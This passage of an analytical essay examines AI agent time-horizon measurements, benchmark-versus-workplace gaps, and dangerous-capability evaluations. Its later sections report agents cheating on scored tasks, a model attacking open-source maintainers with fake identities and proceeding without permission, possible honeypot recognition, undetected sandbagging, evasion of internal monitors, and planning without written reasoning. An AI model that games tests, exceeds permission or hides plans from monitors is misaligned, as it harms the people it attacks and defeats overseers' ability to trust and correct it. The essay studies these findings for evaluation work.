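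| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Any agent with a constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |

All four ratios are well below 0.32. If its failure rate were constant, Opus 4.5 would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks, but METR's curve gives 80% and 33%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concludes that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks", though one could equally say that it is surprisingly unreliable on short ones.

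Failures might still come at a constant rate within each kind of task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on each of two equally common kinds of task, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on one and 20 hours on the other. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, which matches GPT-5's. Among tasks of a given length, GPT-5 also succeeded every time on some and failed every time on others, as this explanation would predict. The test therefore rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, but does not show that agents recover from their mistakes.

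The choice of curve matters most for success rates far from 50%. At 99% success, METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about 4 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result. At 10% success, METR's curve gives over 200 hours and the constant rate gives 16 hours. That difference matters a great deal to an attacker who needs only one success in ten, but METR's suite has too few long tasks to show which estimate is closer.

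### How the estimates have risen

METR reported in its 2025 summary of the paper that models at the time succeeded on almost all tasks that take people less than four minutes. The best model's horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

In January 2026, METR released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because their instructions were confusing, they were easy to reward-hack or their scoring contained errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how four models' 50% horizons changed, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

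| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. The intervals show how much an estimate might change with a completely new set of similar tasks. The upper end for Opus 4.5 on the original suite was about 21 hours, but METR said it would be surprised if the true horizon were 20 hours or more. It attributed the high upper end to a lack of long tasks.

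Every new estimate lies within the original interval, but the trend steepened because the older models' estimates fell and the newer models' rose. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the original suite and 91 times on the new one. The table below gives the doubling times and the annual growth they imply.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
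|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold on both |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold or 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold or 17-fold |

METR did not retest the three oldest models, so the newer figure for "since 2019" uses their original values. Horizons have grown faster since 2024 on both suites. But the difference between 10-fold and 17-fold growth came from changes in the tasks and in which models METR included, not from any new model. Anyone who extrapolates the 89-day figure for several years is relying heavily on those choices.

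In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of curve fitting that keeps the curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January values above are probably somewhat high for the newest models.

A bigger problem was that agents were failing too few tasks. METR needs some failures to estimate the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to half, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its estimate as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but Lee notes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean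 it." In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above that length.

A METR researcher had predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create similar tasks long enough to measure agents through the end of 2026. One reason is the expense. Timing three people on a single 200-hour task at $100 an hour would cost $60,000, and some of them might not finish. People had done only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

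### What to do with runs that cheat

If an agent reads the answer from a file it should not have opened, evaluators can count the run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and the choice can change the horizon several-fold. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, but 20 of those passes come from cheating. If evaluators count the cheating runs as successes, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours. If they leave those runs out, 30 of the remaining 80 succeed, or 37.5%. If they count them as failures, the rate is 30%. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, the horizon would be about 7 hours with the cheating runs left out and about 4 hours with them counted as failures.

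Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure useful work, because a buyer would get nothing from the run. But it may understate ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. Excluding the runs assumes that the agent would have succeeded on them as often as on the others, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes overstates programming ability, though finding a flaw in a scoring program is a skill that matters for hacking. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that differed in how they counted cheating, and warned that they were not robust.

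Instructions and monitoring could make agents cheat less, but the evaluator would still have to find every remaining case. More capable agents may take shortcuts that are harder to spot, and longer runs leave more text to check.

### Human times, scaffolds and budgets

An error that affects every human time equally does not change the doubling time. If all the times were three times too long, every horizon would be too, and the ratio between one model's horizon and the next's would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice the true length for 16-hour tasks. A measured rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16 hours (four doublings) would really be a rise from 1 hour to 8 hours (three doublings), and a measured doubling time of four months would really be more than five. This is a particular concern for METR's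 longest tasks, because so few of them have measured human times.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows how large such errors can be. Its author applied METR's method to 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as recognising a shape from a scatter of points. The author could not afford to time people, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI help. The resulting horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. For three of the tasks, the author also made estimates without seeing the models' answers. These were about a third of the models' estimates for the lowest target scores and an eighth for the highest. Adjusting the estimates for all the tasks to match lowered the horizons three- to eightfold but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

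The same study found that tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had shorter horizons when the target score was high than when it was low. The author suggests that a moderate score may require a lot of routine code, which a model writes quickly, while a very high score may require a clever idea and little code. If a new suite contains more routine work than the old one, horizons will rise even if the agents have not improved.

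The scaffold has mattered less in METR's own comparisons. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in scores was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, and on the new suite their horizons were almost the same in both systems. However, the two scaffolds were fairly similar and general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't show how much a developer could gain by building one for a specific kind of long task.

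A tight token budget can also lower a horizon, because an agent that would have finished with twice as many tokens counts as a failure. This happens mostly on long tasks. METR checks that its limits are high enough, but an agent with a very high limit may spend more than the work is worth. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a different measure that takes spending into account, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

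METR measured the expenditure horizons of six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The models tried to improve an entry that people had already optimised heavily, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. So an agent with a horizon of many hours on METR's usual tasks may still be poor value on a problem where the easy improvements are gone.

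### What a horizon leaves open

An agent with an eight-hour horizon in one field may not be able to do eight-hour jobs in another. METR found similar exponential trends across fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If two fields differed by a factor of 100, an agent with an eight-hour horizon in one could have a horizon of about five minutes in the other. METR's main figure combines several fields, so it doesn't measure ability in a single field such as hacking.

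In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard. He argues that Mythos Preview had not really exhausted METR's tasks, because many would still be too hard for it if the standard were 80% or 95%. He is right that the suite could still measure an 80% horizon after it had become too easy to measure a 50% one, and that a business usually needs much better than even odds. But METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the stricter standard shortens the measured horizon more than it slows its growth. A stricter standard is also wrong for some dangers, since a criminal with many targets can profit from an agent that usually fails.

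Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and says that it is hard to identify anything of substance that the measure shows. He criticises METR for timing a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and for using contrived tasks. METR itself acknowledges that its tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish a mistake. These are good reasons not to translate horizons directly into jobs. But human time did predict which tasks the models would fail, and WeirdML found a similar trend with different tasks and no timed people at all. A meaningless measure would be unlikely to produce either result. (Whether the trend carries over to ordinary work is a separate matter, and the evidence from inside AI companies is less encouraging.)

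Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that saying ability is growing exponentially requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth, and that AI has no such scale. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 8 hours to 16. If failures came at a constant rate during a task, each doubling would mean halving that rate, but the published horizons don't fit a single rate. The trend therefore shows how the length of tasks agents can complete has grown, but not how much more intelligent the models have become. Lewis's objection matters less for a forecast about a specific task, such as a 40-hour network attack, because testing whether an agent can do it doesn't require a general scale of ability.

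### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. On tasks that a computer can check, the exponential trend continued, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise every year.

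The longer tasks can measure agents that had reached the old suite's ceiling, but they make the horizons depend even more on estimates of how long humans take. Because METR changed the tasks again, the increase in doubling time from 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1 to 3.6 months (about 110 days) does not show that progress slowed. Comparing the two rates would require testing the same models on both suites.

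METR also tested work that needs judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, but METR did see progress. It rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both verdicts can be true if the bar was lower than being useful to METR. The task is close to what an AI would have to do to take over METR's own work, and it is hard to score without asking the people who do that work. The result therefore depends on a small group's opinions, and reviewers who know that a model wrote a proposal may judge it more harshly.

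In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release in September. The test uses conceptual arguments that already have ratings, which makes the results easy to calculate. But people disagree about philosophy, and if human ratings are the standard, a model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. This probably isn't why current models do worse than people, but it could make the test less useful as models improve.

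Neither task has an obvious time horizon. Somebody could time a researcher designing an evaluation, but there is no agreed standard for whether the design is good enough. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the weaknesses of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

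The gap has at least two plausible explanations. Models may have had much less useful practice at judgement than at code, because programs can't easily score judgement. Then judgement could keep improving slowly while horizons on checkable tasks double several times a year. Or judgement may lag by a year or two, as the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar might suggest. Two ratings a year apart are too few to tell a slow trend from a delayed one. If the gap is only a delay, METR's researchers should soon start receiving AI-designed evaluations they want to use.

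## Comparing benchmark task lengths with real work

Ordinary work requires judgement, which METR's checkable tasks mostly leave out, and it differs from those tasks in other ways too. Lee points out that tasks at work depend on other tasks, that people change their goals during a project, and that they may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. A program can't score work like that. METR acknowledges, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended. So an agent's horizon at work will usually be shorter than its horizon on a benchmark.

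METR adds to the difference by timing people who are new to the project. Suppose a newcomer needs eight hours to fix a bug, mostly to learn how the program works, and the engineer who wrote the program needs one. An agent that fixes the bug has completed an eight-hour task by METR's measure but saved the company one hour of the engineer's time.

### Code that passes its tests

In March, METR (2026) published a study in which four open-source software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. Agents using five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes to fix faults from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the software-repair benchmark. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and were not told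 which changes were human-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes written by humans, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. An agent whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected only to the style, but in other cases the change broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

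METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The repairs were small too. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, so the study is weak evidence about a week of programming.

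It is also unclear whether the difference is growing. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the gap between the two rates fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no difference in the rates. The NanoGPT speedrun provides a little evidence about newer models. The Decoder reports that the speedrun's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, though many were unoriginal.

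### Developers working with AI

In an earlier METR study, run between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised METR, because the best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The maintainers' reviews offer a partial explanation, since developers still have to repair code that passes its tests but isn't good enough.

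That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

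In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall gain of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. If the missing tasks resembled the 12% group, including them would not raise the average much. But they may have been more like the 20-hour task that AI could finish in two hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration", but the original write-up calls the data only "very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown.

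### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

A productivity trial measures a person and an AI together. OpenAI has published a measure closer to a time horizon at work, based on the tasks that its research staff give to coding agents. According to its September report, an AI system that OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier" examined the staff's sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and left out any with an uncertain outcome.

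This method has the advantage of using work that somebody wanted done, but it introduces errors that METR's method avoids. Nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. An AI judge may overlook the same mistakes as the agent. Leaving out uncertain cases could raise or lower the measured success rate. Suppose 20 tasks in 100 had uncertain outcomes and the agent succeeded on 37 of the other 80, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if the agent failed all the uncertain tasks, to 57%, if it succeeded on all of them.

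The success rates quoted earlier come from OpenAI's follow-up report of 18 November and count only successes without help. By October, they had reached 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Help makes a large difference, since the September report found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI didn't say how often it succeeds.

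The table fills in the range between the two earlier examples, monitoring training runs and writing serving code. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
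| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports completion rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents seem much better at watching and explaining than at building, though this may be partly because building tasks are longer.

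With a spread this wide, the overall success rate can change even if the agents don't. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed on 52% of them. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring, and it rose to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63%. Changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the improvement, as OpenAI warns. They could also hide some of it, because researchers who trust a better agent may give it harder tasks that would take a person just as long as the easier ones.

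Staff have been using the agents more. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000. So the tens of thousands of dollars a day that Mother Jones reported apply to roughly the top tenth of researchers. Much of this use comes from running several agents at once. According to ixbt.com, by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four at a time, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

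List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, and researchers don't pay for it themselves. But in a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its computing, to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to give anything up, but their answers fit the earlier delegation example, where even an unreliable agent saved money. That saving depends on failures being easy to discard, and they aren't always. According to Infobae, some researchers told OpenAI that agents produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before using it on a larger scale.

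### Research questions without a known answer

OpenAI's classifier can judge only tasks with a clear outcome, so its success rates are weak evidence about open-ended research. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on such research using "shadow evaluations", described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, thousands of dollars of credit and computing for experiments to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online.

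The original authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The AI tools they used to review their drafts found many of the faults that the original authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent.

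Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. However, more time would probably not have helped agents that finished early. The logs are better evidence than the rejections, because giving up on a promising idea after a bad test is a mistake regardless of who reviews the paper. Agents that can complete longer checkable tasks may still make this mistake.

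### Naam's factor of 33

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the day of METR's November update, that forecasters should stop relying on benchmark horizons now that AI companies publish data on real work. He calculated that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. He put the figure for Google's agents at about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Benchmark scores would suggest horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100, though Naam acknowledges that the AI Futures Project expected a gap between benchmarks and real work.

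The nine hours and six hours are estimates. Naam started from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The true factor would be about 17 if the rule put OpenAI's models five points too high, and about 66 if it put them five points too low. The rule came from models METR had tested and may not hold for stronger ones. METR has also warned that Anthropic's version of the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

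We can make the comparison without the rule by using a measured horizon. Naam gives METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Mythos Preview is older than the models that OpenAI's staff were using in October, so the ratio is probably higher for those models.

Part of the gap may come from how the tasks are timed. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast as the skilled programmers whom METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, up to a factor of ten reflects who would do the task rather than how well the agent performs. Naam replies that the gaps are larger than tenfold, which is true, but dividing a 33-fold gap by ten leaves only 3.3. Ten is the top of the range, however, and if experts are typically three times as fast, a factor of 11 remains.

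Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says this doesn't change his conclusions much. As a rough check, METR's curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two October rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges). This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon matches Naam's, but this is partly luck, because his figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. If one task in five was impossible at any length, the 80% horizon on the others would be about 44 minutes, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of 12. Leaving out impossible tasks makes the comparison with METR's tasks fairer, but employers still have to deal with such tasks, and a good employee would notice the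 problem and ask about it.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. This claim depends on OpenAI's data, because Google's chart covers only one period. In OpenAI's data, he finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmarks would predict. Repeating the two-point calculation for March, when agents succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, shows how much the result depends on the success rate.

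| OpenAI's agents at work | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the time horizon at work grew 2.6-fold over seven months. That is not much slower than the trend METR reported for checkable tasks, where a doubling time of 3.6 months would give almost fourfold growth over the same period. At an 80% success rate, the horizon at work hardly grew, whereas on METR's own tasks the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

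The 80% figures in the table are not very reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to measure the two success rates. If agents had succeeded on 37% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be flatter and its 80% horizon would fall below ten minutes, even though the agents had done better. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would give a more reliable estimate.

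But slow growth at 80% could also be real. Some failures at work have little to do with a task's length, such as misunderstanding a request or not knowing about a decision made last week. If such failures ruin more than a fifth of tasks, an agent can't reach 80% success at any task length until it makes fewer of them, even if it gets much better at long tasks. Benchmark designers remove many of these problems when they clean up their instructions.

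### From a gap to a delay

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons at work also double every 3.6 months, agents will reach today's benchmark horizons on real tasks in about 18 months. The gap then stays constant, so a forecaster can add 18 months to any date read from the benchmark trend. If horizons at work double every five months, the delay starts at about 25 months and grows by 1.4 months with each further doubling. The table gives the delay in months for three sizes of gap.

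| Gap now | Work horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (Naam's gap if insiders are ten times as fast) | 6 | 9 | 33 |
| 15 (METR's measured horizon for Mythos Preview) | 14 | 20 | 74 |
| 33 (Naam's estimate for OpenAI) | 18 | 25 | 96 |

The last column depends on the unreliable 80% trend, so a delay of between six months and about two years is easier to defend than one of eight years. That range applies only to tasks like those OpenAI's staff delegate. Nobody has measured the horizon needed to calculate a delay for research like that in the shadow evaluations.

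The right delay also depends on the danger. An agent that takes over AI research has to replace insiders who know the project, so a forecast of automated research needs most of this correction. The delay may be shorter for hacking. An agent that breaks into a company's network is an outsider, like the people METR times, and a program can check whether it got in. An attacker with many targets can also manage with a success rate well below 80%. However, mistakes on a defended network have consequences, and people respond to intruders. METR's tasks rarely include either.

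## Testing agents for dangerous capabilities, and the incidents of 2026

To find out whether an agent could break into a network, an evaluator needs a test that resembles a break-in. The evaluator starts with a threat and divides it into steps. Self-replication, for example, requires obtaining a model's files, renting a server, starting the copy and keeping it running. The evaluator then builds a simulation where an agent can try these steps without harming anyone. Testing the steps in sequence is better than testing them separately, because an agent that can do each one may still fail to complete the whole sequence.

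A simulation leaves out some of the obstacles an agent would face in reality. If the simulated hosting company never checks a customer's identity or closes an account, for example, a copy will survive more easily. An agent that passes such a test can do the technical work of copying itself, but its copies might not last long outside the test.

Failures can also mislead evaluators. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. An agent may also fail because it runs out of tokens on a task that a determined attacker would pay to finish. Evaluators therefore need to run many attempts with large token budgets.

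### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps.

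AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed at it, which makes a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains are not limited to one family of models.

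Real networks are harder to attack than those in AISI's tests, where the agent starts with access to a network that no one is defending and alarms carry no penalty. An agent could pass by trying everything without avoiding detection, which might quickly get it caught on a well-monitored network. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. AISI plans to build tests with active defenders, partly because tests without them will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

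AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, using a separate set of shorter tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

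Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI had estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months from that model's release would have given about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Neither model failed often enough for AISI to measure its horizon well, so AISI can't tell whether progress has become permanently faster or jumped once. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and has only a few timings for the longest six.

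### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, so taking over an undefended network is not enough to reach it. OpenAI based its September decision about GPT-6 Astra on automated tests and on assessments led by security experts.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

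These results are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI's detailed examples cover only browsers and an operating system, though a flaw in a popular browser exposes every computer that runs it. An outside test by the security company Irregular gave mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. But on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the hardest category. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied its threshold cautiously, which is sensible because rating a model too low could lead to an attack on critical systems.

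### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators also test whether an agent will attack targets nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI does this with "honeypots", tempting targets that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

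Astra may really be better behaved, or it may have recognised the honeypots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists test recognition among the limitations of the company's alignment evaluations. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Outside evaluators did see such failures. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes simulations in which Astra created fake identities and attacked the people who maintain open-source software. It sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it. Socket points out that OpenAI included these findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement.

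These findings don't prove that Astra recognised the honeypots, because it may attack one kind of target and leave another alone. Comparing models is also difficult, because completing an attack depends on both a model's tendency to start one and its skill. Suppose two models each start attacks in 40% of runs, but the first finishes a quarter of them and the second finishes them all. The first completes an attack in 10% of runs and the second in 40%. An evaluator who counts only completed attacks could mistake the second model's greater skill for a greater tendency to attack.

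A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, it went undetected, and when asked to commit sabotage, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. These results provide little evidence of how often Astra would do either unprompted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Still, a failed capability test is less reassuring when a model can fail on purpose without anyone noticing.

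### Planning without written steps

OpenAI's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, so they can miss a plan the model doesn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, measured how long a task Astra can do without written reasoning. The researchers gave it 37 sets of problems, including mathematics, puzzles and programming. They told it to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning text. They concluded that Astra has a 50% time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 had been 3 minutes.

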